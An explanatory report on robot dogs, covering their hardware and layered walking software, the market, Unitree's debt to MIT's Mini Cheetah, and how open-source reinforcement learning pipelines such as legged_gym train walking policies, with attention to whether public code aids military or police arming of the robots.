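# Open-source locomotion controllers and the military and policing uses of robot dogs

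## Robot dogs, their walking software and who makes them

A robot dog, which engineers call a quadruped, is a four-legged walking robot that usually weighs 10 to 80 kg. It follows a set route or a person steers it by remote control. Factories and power companies buy robot dogs to read gauges and find leaks, universities buy them for research, and small ones also sell as toys and stage performers. Police forces and armies mostly use them to carry cameras, including up stairs, though American and Chinese troops have also tried them with weapons on their backs.

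Much of the software that teaches robot dogs to walk is free to download, which raises the worry that people who publish it are helping others to arm robots. Whether that worry is justified depends on what the software does and what a buyer already gets with the robot.

### The machine

Nearly all current models share one layout. Each of the four legs has three electric motors: one swings the leg sideways at the hip, one swings it forwards and back, and one bends the knee. The trunk holds a battery and a computer. Sensors measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial sensor measures how the body tilts and turns. Most models add cameras, and many add a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A radio link connects the robot to the operator's tablet or handset. The layout varies little with price. Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan*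 (2026) lists the same twelve joint motors for a new home collectible with a body of about 19 kg.

Robot dogs are slower than wheeled robots, but they can reach places that wheeled robots can't. In *Quadruped State of The Market*, Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli (2025) compared the options for industrial sites and put robot dogs at 0.75 to 1 m/s, against about 2 m/s for wheeled robots. A robot dog can climb stairs, step across gaps of about 30 cm and turn round in corridors where a wheeled or tracked machine would get stuck. Drones are faster and cheaper still, but their batteries run out after 30 to 45 minutes, while a robot dog can work for hours. Knuhtsen and colleagues credit much of the recent boom in robot dogs to better parts. A battery that weighed about 12 kg in 2010 now weighs about 6 kg, and cheap electric motors have replaced leaky hydraulics that cost thousands of dollars.

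### From a command to a step

The software comes in layers, each of which passes a simpler instruction to the one below it.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator interface | A person's taps and joystick movements | A speed command or a destination |
| Navigation | A destination, a map, camera and lidar data | A speed command, such as "forward at 1 m/s" |
| Locomotion controller | The speed command, joint angles, body tilt | A target angle for each of the twelve joints |
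| Motor control | The target angle for one joint | Electric current in that joint's motor |

The payload is whatever the robot carries, such as a camera, an arm, a gas detector or a weapon. It is not part of this stack and has its own controls.

Motor control makes each joint behave like a spring with a damper. If $q$ is the measured angle of the joint and $q^{*}$ is the target, a common rule for the torque is

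$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and harder the further away it is. The second term resists fast movement, so the leg doesn't swing back and forth. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the stiffness and the damping.

The locomotion controller supplies the targets, which is the hard part. A robot that held its legs in a fixed pose would topple if shoved, so the controller reads the sensors tens or hundreds of times a second and each time issues twelve new targets that place the feet where they will keep the body up. Engineers can derive these targets from the equations of motion. They can also train a neural network, called a policy, to produce them through trial and error in a simulator, and then copy the network onto the robot.

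A locomotion controller takes in a speed, some angles and perhaps the height of the ground ahead, and outputs one number for each of the robot's twelve joints. It does not choose whom to shoot at, and it does not aim or fire. Walking software still matters to anyone who wants to mount a weapon, because a heavy or jolting payload upsets the robot's balance and a better controller copes with more of it. But the robots on sale already carry a fair amount. Knuhtsen and colleagues list a walking payload of 20 kg for the B1, an industrial model from the Chinese maker Unitree, and 40 kg for its successor, the B2.

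### Who is steering, and who would fire

Reporters call robot dogs "autonomous" for many different reasons, which makes it easy to miss a distinction that matters a great deal when the robot carries a gun.

When a robot dog is teleoperated, a person steers it while watching its camera feed. The robot still balances by itself, because nobody could control twelve joints by hand. Footage of a robot dog trotting over rubble or recovering from a kick is therefore not evidence that it is moving without an operator.

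With automatic navigation, the robot steers itself along a stored route, or finds its own way to a point on a map and avoids obstacles as it goes. Industrial customers want this, but as of October 2025 it was still patchy. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Western robots could plan paths around people and hazards, but they often needed printed markers, similar to QR codes, to line up for an inspection, and some stopped when people moved about in front of them. The analysts knew less about Unitree's in-house software, but guessed that it offered little beyond preset actions and teleoperation. Other companies, such as FieldAI and Skild AI, sell navigation software to fill these gaps.

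Autonomous use of force means that a machine selects a person or an object and attacks it without a human decision. This would require software to recognise targets and control a weapon, which walking and navigation software doesn't provide. Some Chinese military writers look forward to such systems. In *Embodied AI*, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) describe an assessment in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's official newspaper, of a future in which robots observe, decide and act on the battlefield by themselves. Present unmanned systems generally still need people to some degree. An armed robot dog can patrol by itself while a soldier elsewhere controls the trigger, so a reader can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether a person controls the weapon.

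### What comes in the box

Every commercial robot dog can walk on the day it arrives because the manufacturer installs its walking software, called the stock controller, before sale. Most owners never need to think about it. When Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, opened general sales to US businesses in 2020, the base price covered a robot, two batteries, a charger, a case and a tablet to steer with, according to The Robot Report's *Spot commercial availability a milestone for quadrupeds*. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) lists payloads, software and services as items a customer can order along with the robot. The company also keeps adding features. An update in early 2026 gave every Spot owner seven dances to start from the tablet, without an extra licence (The Robot Report, 2026).

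A customer who writes software for a robot dog can often send it high-level commands, such as a speed or a direction, and let the stock controller move the legs. Replacing the stock controller is harder because it requires low-level access, meaning the permission and software to command the joints directly, and makers often charge more for this. The Air and Pro versions of Unitree's small Go2 accept only standard commands to walk, run or dance, while the EDU version lets buyers add their own software and change the gait. Boston Dynamics licenses joint-level control of Spot separately, for research.

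This pricing matters to the debate about public code because someone who only wants a robot to carry something can buy the cheaper version and doesn't need the downloads. A laboratory that wants to test a downloaded policy has to pay extra for a suitable robot.

### Who makes them, and who buys them

The market is growing fast, and Chinese companies supply most of it. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted about 35,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (2026) gives the largest shares as 37% for Unitree, 16% for AgiQuad, 13% for Genisom AI and 10% for Deep Robotics, all Chinese. Only about a fifth of the robots were medium-sized or large. *지난해 4족보행 로봇 시장, 중국이 90% 이상 장악* (권, 2026) gives Counterpoint's total for all of 2025 as 46,000, with more than 90% from Chinese firms.

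China's own industry ministry puts Chinese companies' share of global sales lower, at nearly 70% in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026). It is unclear whether the ministry measured units sold or revenue. Measuring revenue would explain at least part of the gap, since Western models cost so much more.

**Unitree**, founded in Hangzhou in 2016, is the largest maker by volume. The 70% share of world sales still attributed to it is a 2023 figure. According to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), the company sold 33,294 robot dogs from 2023 to 2025. Subtracting 3,121 for 2023 and 7,136 for 2024 leaves about 23,000 for 2025, very roughly half of Counterpoint's world total. Unitree's share has therefore fallen since 2023, although its annual sales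 have multiplied. Martina, reporting for Reuters, gave 18,000 for 2025, but that matches the 17,946 that Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026) attributes to the first three quarters alone.

Unitree's main advantage is price. The Go2 starts at $1,600, and the heavier B series sells for under $100,000 in the United States, according to Martina. Gasgoo reported that Unitree's average revenue per robot dog fell from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to about 27,000 yuan (roughly $4,000) in the first nine months of 2025. The Go series draws heavily on a design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

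Research, education and consumers accounted for around 80% of Unitree's robot dogs in 2024, according to a company statement covered by Chen in *Unitree Technology plans IPO filing in Q4*. Counterpoint's figure for the first half of 2026 is similar, at over 70% for entertainment, science and education, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球四足机器人出货3.5万台，中国包揽九成* (2026). Low prices helped Unitree win over laboratories in particular. Boston Dynamics' Spot was too expensive for most of them, a columnist argued in ThePrint's *How China trains robot dogs* (2025), and a community of developers grew up around Unitree's cheaper machine. American police departments are also buying from Unitree, according to an executive at its competitor Boston Dynamics, who spoke at a congressional hearing that CyberScoop covered in March 2026.

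**Boston Dynamics**, based in Massachusetts, had roughly 2,000 Spot robots in operation by late 2025. The company said in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) that most of its customers were manufacturers and utilities, but that police interest had surged over the previous two years. Spot's base price was $74,500 at its 2020 launch, but the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons.

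**Ghost Robotics**, a Philadelphia company, depends on governments far more than the others do. Its Vision 60 sells for more than $165,000. Martina reported that the company has shipped about 1,000, mostly to military and government customers for surveillance and search, and that its first customer was the command that oversees the US Navy SEALs. The South Korean defence firm LIG bought 60% of Ghost Robotics in 2024.

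**ANYbotics** came out of the Swiss university ETH Zurich in 2016. It sells the ANYmal, a robot sealed against dust and water, for places such as mines and offshore rigs where salt would ruin a less protected machine. Knuhtsen and colleagues put its revenue below $27 million a year. They also found that Western makers typically offer their robots as a service for around $10,000 a month.

**Deep Robotics**, also from Hangzhou, concentrates on industrial inspection. It shipped 10% of all robot dogs in the first half of 2026 and 26% of the roughly 14,000 that went to industry. Each share comes to about 3,500 robots, so nearly all of its robots must go to industrial customers. Unitree ranked only fourth in that segment.

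### What "open source" can mean for a robot dog

Software is open source, strictly speaking, when anyone may read it, use it, change it and pass it on. Around robot dogs people use the phrase more loosely, for any of the following:

- **Mechanical designs:** drawings and specifications of the legs, motors and gears, from which somebody could build or copy a robot.
- **The simulator and robot model:** a physics program, plus a file that lists the robot's dimensions, masses and joint limits.
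- **Training code:** the learning algorithm and the reward function, which scores the simulated robot's behaviour. Together with the simulator and robot model, this makes up a training pipeline.
- **Trained weights:** the numbers inside a finished policy, which a user can run without training anything.
- **Deployment code:** the program on the physical robot that feeds sensor readings to the policy and sends its output to the motors.

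A release may contain only one or two of the training code, the weights and the deployment code. Someone with the training code but no weights still has to train the policy, and weights can't control a robot without deployment code. A policy trained for one robot may well make another with different proportions fall over. Unitree had published 43 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub by February 2026, including reinforcement learning code for walking, but a company can publish such code while keeping its robots' stock controller private.

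The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that forbid a particular field of use, such as weapons. A developer can still publish code with a "no military use" term, but the code would not be open source by that definition.

When a robot dog turns up in a war, a police operation or a trade dispute, then, there are three things to ask:

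1. **Whose walking software was running?** It could be the maker's stock controller, the owner's own work or a policy from a public release. Photographs rarely settle this. Without other evidence the stock controller is the likeliest answer, since it comes with the robot.
2. **What restriction applied?** Candidates include the seller's terms, the 2022 pledge by several manufacturers not to arm their robots, export controls and import bans. Some of these cover the machine and leave the code alone.
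3. **Did public code make a difference?** The term for this is misuse uplift: what a person can do with a released tool beyond what he could do without it. The right comparison is with the robot as it comes out of the box, which can already walk.

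## MIT's Mini Cheetah and Unitree's Go series

Unitree's best-selling robot dogs grew out of ideas that American university laboratories published, and the US military paid for much of that work. Martina (2026) reported this for Reuters in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, based on interviews with researchers who took part and a former defence technology official. He found nothing underhanded, since the researchers had published their findings openly to advance the field. But "copying" can mean borrowing a principle, a shape or a program, and the evidence for each is very different in Unitree's case.

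### The Army and DARPA programmes

From 2010 to 2020 the US Army funded the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a joint research programme involving government, universities and industry. Its members included the University of Pennsylvania, MIT, Boston Dynamics and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The main commercial partner was General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank. MIT's Biomimetic Robotics Lab, which built a series of running robots called Cheetah, also received money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

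At the time, the most agile legged robots were still hydraulic. The MIT lab showed that electric motors could drive a fast runner if the whole leg was designed for them. In 2016 a Pennsylvania group built on this work. According to Martina, the group removed the heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the legs. One member, Gavin Kenneally, later founded Ghost Robotics, so the American military's main supplier of robot dogs and that supplier's largest Chinese competitor both build on the same research.

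### Why a motor with little gearing suits a leg

An electric motor works best at high speed and low torque, and a leg needs the opposite. The usual remedy is a gearbox. With a gear ratio of $n$, the motor turns $n$ times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets roughly $n$ times the motor's torque. But the gearbox also magnifies the motor's resistance to being sped up or slowed down. If the spinning part of the motor has inertia $I$, then someone pushing on the leg feels

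$$I_{\text{joint}} = n^2 I$$

At a gear ratio of 6:1, the motor's inertia feels 36 times as large at the leg, and at 60:1, 3,600 times. A highly geared leg therefore can't give way quickly when the foot hits a stone, and the gear teeth bear the impact. Friction in the gears also masks smaller forces from the ground, so the motor's current is a poor guide to the force on the foot.

When a leg has little gearing, a push on the foot easily turns the motor. An electric motor's torque is nearly proportional to its current, so the controller can set the force on the foot by setting the current. It can also estimate that force without a sensor in the foot, and use a position sensor on the motor to measure how far the leg has yielded. Engineers call this kind of motor unit a proprioceptive actuator, after the body's sense of its own position. *腿足机器人高爆发电机驱动关节与控制* (孟, 黄 and colleagues, 2022) gives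 MIT's Cheetah as its example of the approach.

Speed matters because feet touch the ground so briefly. When the Cheetah 2 ran at 6 m/s, each contact lasted 80 milliseconds, notes Katz (2018), in *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots*, the master's thesis behind the Mini Cheetah. Benjamin Katz also worked out what a collision does to the gears. If a leg swinging at angular speed $\omega$ stops dead, the peak torque on the gear next to the motor is

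$$\tau_{\text{peak}} = n\, I\, \omega\, \omega_0$$

Here $\omega_0$ is the frequency at which the motor would bounce on the springiness of the leg, and a stiffer leg raises it. Katz's gear could take 11 newton metres (Nm). At 6:1, and with the joint at its top speed, the gear would survive a collision if this frequency were no more than about 101 Hz. The drive belt to the knee already lowered the frequency to around 30 Hz, so the leg needed no special spring. With ten times the gearing and the same collision speed, the limit would have been about 10 Hz.

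Designers who want high gearing usually add a spring between the gearbox and the leg, as ETH Zurich did in the ANYmal. The spring protects the gears, but it slows the response and requires more sensors. With low gearing, the motor has to produce most of the torque itself and gets hot. Katz's actuator could produce 17 Nm briefly but only 6.9 Nm continuously.

### A $300 actuator

The earlier Cheetahs used custom motors that were far too expensive for most laboratories. Katz made the same approach cheap. In his bachelor's thesis, *Low cost, high performance actuators for dynamic robots* (2016), he had already pointed out that the drone boom had produced powerful, very cheap motors that roboticists mostly ignored. For his master's thesis, he bought a motor for large drones at $60 to $90, fitted a set of stock 6:1 gears inside it and added a control board. The parts for one actuator cost about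 $300, between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of the earlier Cheetahs' actuators.

The Mini Cheetah used twelve of these actuators. It weighed 9 kg, and all its hardware cost less than one actuator of the full-sized machine. The battery came from a cordless drill, and the feet were foam-filled squash balls. Katz put the knee motor at the hip and ran a belt through the hollow thigh, so the lower leg weighed just 55 g without its foot. Light legs swing quickly and barely disturb the body. The belt also provided a further 1.55:1 reduction, which gave the knee more torque.

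Katz wrote that "very little is novel" about the work and hoped that documenting it would help others adopt the approach, which he credited to MIT's earlier Cheetahs. He mentioned Minitaur, Pennsylvania's gearless robot, when discussing which motor to buy. The Army-funded work at Pennsylvania was therefore probably less central to the Mini Cheetah than readers of the Reuters story might suppose, although MIT's lab also had military funding.

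### What MIT released, and how the controller worked

Katz's thesis linked to the circuit designs and firmware for the actuators, but not to the mechanical drawings. When readers of his blog post *Hello There, Mini Cheetah* (Katz, 2019) asked for the drawings, he said he hoped to share them eventually and gave "Licensing" as the reason he couldn't. In 2023 another reader asked whether a commercial product based on the thesis would need a licence. Katz replied that it wouldn't, but a blog comment is not a formal grant of rights from MIT.

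Jared Di Carlo, who wrote nearly all of the robot's walking software, later released it as open source. Di Carlo (2020), in *Software and control design for the MIT Cheetah quadruped robots*, counted seven other research groups using the software, which included example controllers for walking, running and a backflip. It came under the MIT License, which a reader quoted in a comment on Hackaday's *MIT Mini Cheetah Made and Improved in China* (2019). The licence lets anyone, including foreign companies, sell the code if they keep the copyright notice, and like other open-source licences it doesn't prohibit use in weapons.

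Di Carlo's walking controller was of the kind that works from equations of motion, which engineers call model-based. In outline, it repeated these steps many times a second:

1. **Simplify the robot.** The controller treats the body as one rigid block and ignores the mass of the legs, which is reasonable because they are so light.
2. **Look ahead.** A gait timetable, such as a trot, fixes which feet will be on the ground over the next fraction of a second.
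3. **Choose the forces.** The controller searches for the ground forces that will keep the block closest to the commanded speed, height and tilt.
4. **Move the legs.** It turns the chosen forces into joint torques for the feet on the ground and swings the other feet towards their next footholds.

The physics in the third step is mostly Newton's second law. For a body of mass $m$ at position $p$, with a force $f_i$ from the ground on each foot,

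$$m\ddot{p} = \sum_i f_i + m g$$

where $g$ is the downward acceleration of gravity. A similar equation covers rotation. The feet can push on the ground but not pull on it, and the sideways force must stay below the limit of friction or the foot will slip. With these simplifications the search becomes a convex optimisation problem, meaning that a solver can't get stuck on a second-best answer, so a computer on board can solve it fast enough. The fourth step uses the rule $\tau = J^{T}F$, where $F$ is the force that the foot should exert on the ground and the matrix $J$ describes the geometry of the leg. It relies on motors that deliver the torque they are told to, which is where the low gearing comes in.

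For the backflip, a computer instead planned the joint torques in advance, and the robot played them back with small corrections. According to Katz's blog, it was the first backflip by a four-legged robot and succeeded on the first try. Katz also warned that the same program would almost certainly fail if the robot started on a slope.

The developer of *Quadruped Controller*, an experienced roboticist, wrote a working controller and state estimator after reading two of the MIT group's papers, without needing the released code.

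### Copies on AliExpress

Katz told Martina that Chinese companies were selling copies of his actuator on the shopping site AliExpress within six months of the thesis. Copies of the whole robot followed about six months later, and Hackaday found one for sale at $12,728 in October 2019. A Hackaday commenter who had bought two of the copied actuators liked the motor and gearbox but called the control board useless, even though Katz's board design and firmware were free to download.

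Katz later bought one of the robots and took it apart for *Mini Cheetah Clone Teardown* (Katz, 2022). It came from Dogotix, a small Shenzhen company with no stated connection to Unitree. The makers had copied even details that served no purpose, such as the three-piece thigh, which Katz had built that way because he had originally planned a different leg and didn't want to machine new parts. The feet were still squash balls, and the computer and its interface board were nearly unchanged.

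But the copy also improved on the original in some ways. Its makers had cast the leg parts in moulds, which suits larger production runs, and added protection against excessive current. Cheap magnetic sensors let the robot detect the position of its legs when switched on, whereas an operator had to put the original's legs in a set pose first. Katz called the clones "a dream outcome", having once joked about buying his own design from China for less than it cost him to build.

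### From Wang's thesis to the Go2

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, was building four-legged robots well before the Mini Cheetah existed. He began as a postgraduate at Shanghai University in 2013 and chose battery-powered electric motors because hydraulic robots were so big and expensive, he said in KrASIA's *Unitree Robotics develops personal robot dogs that can jog with you*. His robot XDog used cheap brushless motors with the rotor on the outside, a type common in drones, according to ICRA 2024's *Xingxing Wang*. So Wang and Katz were both trying such motors by 2016.

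Wang's master's thesis of that year is titled "Development and Testing of a New Electric Driven Four legged Robot" in the translation by Fast Technology's *Netizens have dug up the master's thesis of Yushu CEO Wang Xingxing* (2025). Martina read the thesis and found that Wang cited MIT's work, including earlier Cheetahs, and called the lab's contributions "pioneering". Wang also cited Kenneally's Army-funded paper, and listed defence and security alongside family and education as possible uses for his findings.

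By 2017, a year after its founding, Unitree had a 22 kg robot dog called Laikago, which used motors Unitree designed itself and lasted two to three hours on a charge, 雷锋网 reported. Katz had not yet finished his thesis. The Go1 followed in 2021 and the Go2 in 2023. Kenneally told Martina that the Army-funded project turned into "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any ...". Unitree's revenue from robot dogs rose from 119 million yuan in 2023 to 698 million in 2025, according to 张's *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (2026). The August 2026 share offering valued the whole company at about $9 billion, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026).

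### Principles, dimensions and code

The evidence of copying is strongest for principles. Wang's citations show that he knew the published American work, and Martina found that the thesis set out principles consistent with MIT's. Borrowing principles is normal in engineering, and Katz borrowed them from the earlier Cheetahs.

Katz told Martina that the Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's dimensions almost "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, who worked in the MIT lab at the same time as Katz, said that Unitree had copied the Mini Cheetah's shape, structure and design. Neither man published measurements of a Go robot, so the case against Unitree is weaker than the one against Dogotix, where Katz photographed the parts.

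The motors, at least, are not a straight copy. TUM's *Go1* lists torques of 23.7 Nm at the body and thigh joints, about 40% above Katz's 17 Nm, and 35.55 Nm at the knee. The knee figure is exactly 1.5 times the other, which suggests that Unitree uses one motor design throughout, with extra gearing at the knee. The Mini Cheetah has the same arrangement, with a slightly different ratio.

There is no public evidence that Unitree copied MIT's code. Katz and Ramos talked about hardware, and neither accused the company of using MIT's software, which the MIT License would have allowed anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule out copying because Unitree's stock controller is private, but the company had a robot walking in 2017, so it clearly had its own walking software before Di Carlo's release.

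Unitree says on its *About Us* page that it "independently developed the motors, reducers, controllers, and even some sensors", and elsewhere makes a similar claim about its motion control algorithms. These statements can be true even if the general approach and the proportions came from MIT, because designing a motor for mass production is a large job. Ramos agrees with Unitree on this much, crediting it with "proper engineering" and saying that turning the design into a practical product was "all on them".

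### Whether secrecy would have helped

None of the American robotics researchers who spoke to Martina wanted to keep such government-funded research secret. They thought the United States had failed at production. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said the country needed capital, skilled workers and parts suppliers, among other things. Katz had decided against manufacturing his actuator because he thought there was no market for it. Jaret Riddick, who had overseen the Army project, said it had kick-started an American industry, but that without support for large-scale production Unitree "just kind of consumed that space".

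The copying arguably helped American research too. Katz said that robotics had advanced a lot because actuators became so easy to get. MIT and Harvard bought Unitree robots for their own work, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). In 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver to buy two Go2s, on the grounds that there weren't enough American robots of satisfactory quality, though Martina couldn't establish whether the purchase went ahead.

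Researchers have an interest in being allowed to publish, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself. Kenneally's opinion counts for a little more because his company competes with Unitree and would have benefited if Unitree had learned less.

The opposing argument concerns who uses the robots now. Chinese state television has shown Unitree machines with troops, including one firing a rifle, and in June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies. Kharon, a firm that investigates such links, reported that Unitree's ties to China's defence sector are more extensive than people had thought. Unitree says its products are for civilian use. Still, American taxpayers paid for research that gave a head start to a company whose robots now appear in a rival army's exercises, and the researchers' point about factories doesn't undo that harm.

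It is much less clear that secrecy would have prevented it. MIT withheld the mechanical drawings, but complete copies of the Mini Cheetah were on sale within about a year and a half of the thesis. Withholding the thesis too would probably have delayed the clones, since Katz had listed part numbers for the gears and explained how to avoid assembly faults. But it would not have stopped Wang, who already had a company and a walking robot. To keep the principles from him, the US government would also have had to classify the earlier Cheetah papers and Pennsylvania's 2016 paper, years before anyone knew that a cheap robot dog would sell. American laboratories and start-ups outside the programme would then have lost access to them too.

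## Public code for training a robot dog to walk

MIT's controller for the Mini Cheetah calculated each step from equations of motion. Much of the public walking code that followed instead trains a neural network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. legged_gym, a training pipeline from ETH Zurich and the chip maker NVIDIA, made this training fast. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports that it trained the ANYmal robot in under four minutes for flat ground and in under 20 for stairs and rough terrain. Earlier policies for rough ground had taken 12 hours to train for robots that walked blind, and 82 to 120 hours for robots that measured the terrain ahead.

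legged_gym is out of date by now, but newer pipelines still follow most of its design, often down to the number of simulated robots.

### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

A robot controlled by a network that starts from random numbers falls over at once, and the network needs an enormous amount of training. Earlier simulators ran the physics on a computer's main processor, which could handle perhaps a hundred robots at a time, and sent the results to the graphics card (GPU) that trained the network. Moving the data could take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's calculations.

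legged_gym uses NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Gym, which keeps the physics, the scoring and the training on one GPU. It can therefore run 4,096 copies of the robot at once, and the copies pass through each other like ghosts. On rough terrain this takes about 6 GB of graphics memory if nobody watches the robots on screen, and many gaming cards have more than that. To save time, Rudin and colleagues also simplified the robot model so that only the feet, shanks, knees and trunk could touch anything.

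### 48 numbers in, 12 numbers out

Fifty times a second, the policy receives a list of numbers about the robot's state, called the observation. On flat ground the list has 48 entries:

| Entry | How many |
|---|---|
| Speed of the body in three directions | 3 |
| Rotation speed of the body about three axes | 3 |
| Direction of gravity, relative to the body | 3 |
| The command: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate | 3 |
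| Angle of each joint, relative to the standing pose | 12 |
| Speed of each joint | 12 |
| The policy's previous output | 12 |

The gravity entries show how far the body tilts. For stairs and rough ground, legged_gym adds 108 measurements of terrain height around the robot, which come from a lidar map on the physical machine. The documentation page *legged_robot_config.py* for LeggedGym-Ex, a later offshoot, still lists 48 observations, 12 outputs and 4,096 robots as the defaults.

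A real robot has no sensor for some of these entries. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) describe a policy for Unitree's Go1 that takes the same 48 inputs. They had to estimate the body's speed with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. Their network has three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, with about 190,000 adjustable numbers. It is small enough that a Jetson Nano, a small computer popular with hobbyists, could run it up to 400 times a second without using its GPU.

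The network's output is one number $a$ for each joint. The software scales it and adds it to the joint's angle in the standing pose, which gives the target angle:

$$q^{*} = q_{\text{stand}} + s\,a$$

At the start of training the outputs are close to zero, so the robot begins with small movements around a standing pose. The motor turns the target into a torque using the usual spring-and-damper rule, $\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$. On the Go1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set $s$ to 0.2, $k_p$ to 20 and $k_d$ to 0.5. If the network outputs 1.0 for a joint that is at its standing angle and already turning towards the target at 2 radians per second, the target is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) away and the torque is $20 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 2 = 3$ newton metres (Nm).

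These springs are so soft that a knee needing 6 Nm to hold up its share of the robot's weight comes to rest 0.3 radians short of the target. The network therefore has to learn targets well beyond the angle the leg should reach, and it learns them for one stiffness. If someone copies the policy to a robot with different motor settings, the robot will walk differently or fall.

### The reward function

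After each step the simulator scores every robot. In legged_gym the score has nine terms, and the most important compares the commanded speed $v^{*}$ with the actual speed $v$:

$$r_{\text{speed}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|v^{*} - v|^2}{0.25}\right)$$

A robot commanded to walk at 1.0 m/s scores $e^{-0.16}$, or 0.85, if it walks at 0.8 m/s. At 0.5 m/s it scores $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and if it stands still it scores 0.02. A robot early in training that moves at 0.1 m/s scores 0.04, and it gains little from a slight improvement because the curve is nearly flat far from the target.

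A similar term with half the weight rewards the right turning rate. Most of the other terms penalize faults such as high torques, sudden changes in the joint targets and knees hitting the ground. If the trunk touches the ground, that counts as a crash and the robot starts again.

The weights determine how these goals trade off. The penalty for vertical movement is four times the square of the vertical speed, so a robot that bounces at 0.2 m/s loses $4 \times 0.04 = 0.16$, about as much as it would lose by walking at 0.8 m/s instead of the commanded 1.0 m/s. With a smaller penalty, a bouncy robot that matched its commanded speed exactly would score higher than a smooth one that was a little slow.

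No reward term in legged_gym prescribes a gait. The policies always settled on a trot, but often dragged a leg or held the body unusually high or low, so Rudin and colleagues had to adjust the reward weights until the gait was suitable for the real robot. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) argue in *MuJoCo Playground* that this is why fast training matters so much. What a robot should do is a human preference, and people often discover what they left out of the reward only when they see the robot move. They then change a weight and train again, which is manageable if training takes ten minutes.

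### How the policy improves

legged_gym adjusts the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. During training the network's output is the centre of a probability distribution, and the simulator draws the actual action at random from around it. The robots therefore keep trying small variations. PPO makes the variations that worked better more likely:

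1. **Collect.** Each of the 4,096 robots takes 24 steps with the current policy, just under half a second of walking. That makes $4{,}096 \times 24 = 98{,}304$ samples.
2. **Compare.** A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. The difference between what followed and what the critic expected is the advantage, $\hat{A}$. Later rewards count for less, by 1% per step, so a reward two seconds away counts for about a third.
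3. **Adjust.** The algorithm changes the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. **Repeat.** It discards the samples and collects new ones with the changed policy.

The danger is in the third step. The samples show what happened under the old policy, and if the new one differs too much, they say little about how it will behave. One large change can ruin a gait that took hundreds of updates to learn. PPO therefore limits how much the policy can gain from each batch. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, write out the quantity that the algorithm maximises:

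$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. In legged_gym $\epsilon$ is 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If an action has an advantage of 1 and the new policy makes it 1.1 times as likely, the objective is 1.1. If the new policy makes it 1.5 times as likely, clipping limits the objective to 1.2, so making the action more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't increase the objective further. For an action with an advantage of −1, the objective stops increasing once the action is 0.8 times as likely as before. But if that action has become 1.5 times as likely, the objective is the minimum of −1.5 and the clipped −1.2, which is −1.5, and making the action less likely still increases it.

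Rudin and colleagues split each batch into four parts and went through it five times. They processed 1,500 batches in under 20 minutes, for a total of 147 million samples, equivalent to about 34 days of walking.

They also found that adding simulated robots can make learning worse. When the number of samples per update is fixed, using more robots means fewer steps for each, and learning suffered when those steps covered much less than half a second of simulated time. Between 2,048 and 4,096 robots gave the best balance of speed and quality.

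The simulator restarts each robot after 20 seconds. If the code treats this like a fall, the critic learns that a robot walking well may suddenly stop earning reward. Adding the critic's estimate of the reward still to come fixed the problem and raised the total reward by 10% to 20%. Popular libraries had overlooked this. A capable engineer could have rebuilt legged_gym from a textbook, but would probably have lost time to details like this one.

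### Randomised friction, mass and pushes

A policy trained in only one idealised simulation tends to exploit its quirks. To prevent this, engineers randomly vary the simulation, a technique called domain randomisation. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the observations based on measurements from the real ANYmal, and simulated a shove every ten seconds by changing the robots' speed by up to 1 m/s. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also varied the masses of the robot's parts, from 0.8 to 1.3 times their true values, and shifted its centre of mass.

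The policy doesn't receive the friction or the mass as an input, so it has to learn a way of walking that works across the range. But *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) points out that if the designer varies too much at once, some of the resulting situations are impossible to walk in and the robot struggles to learn at all.

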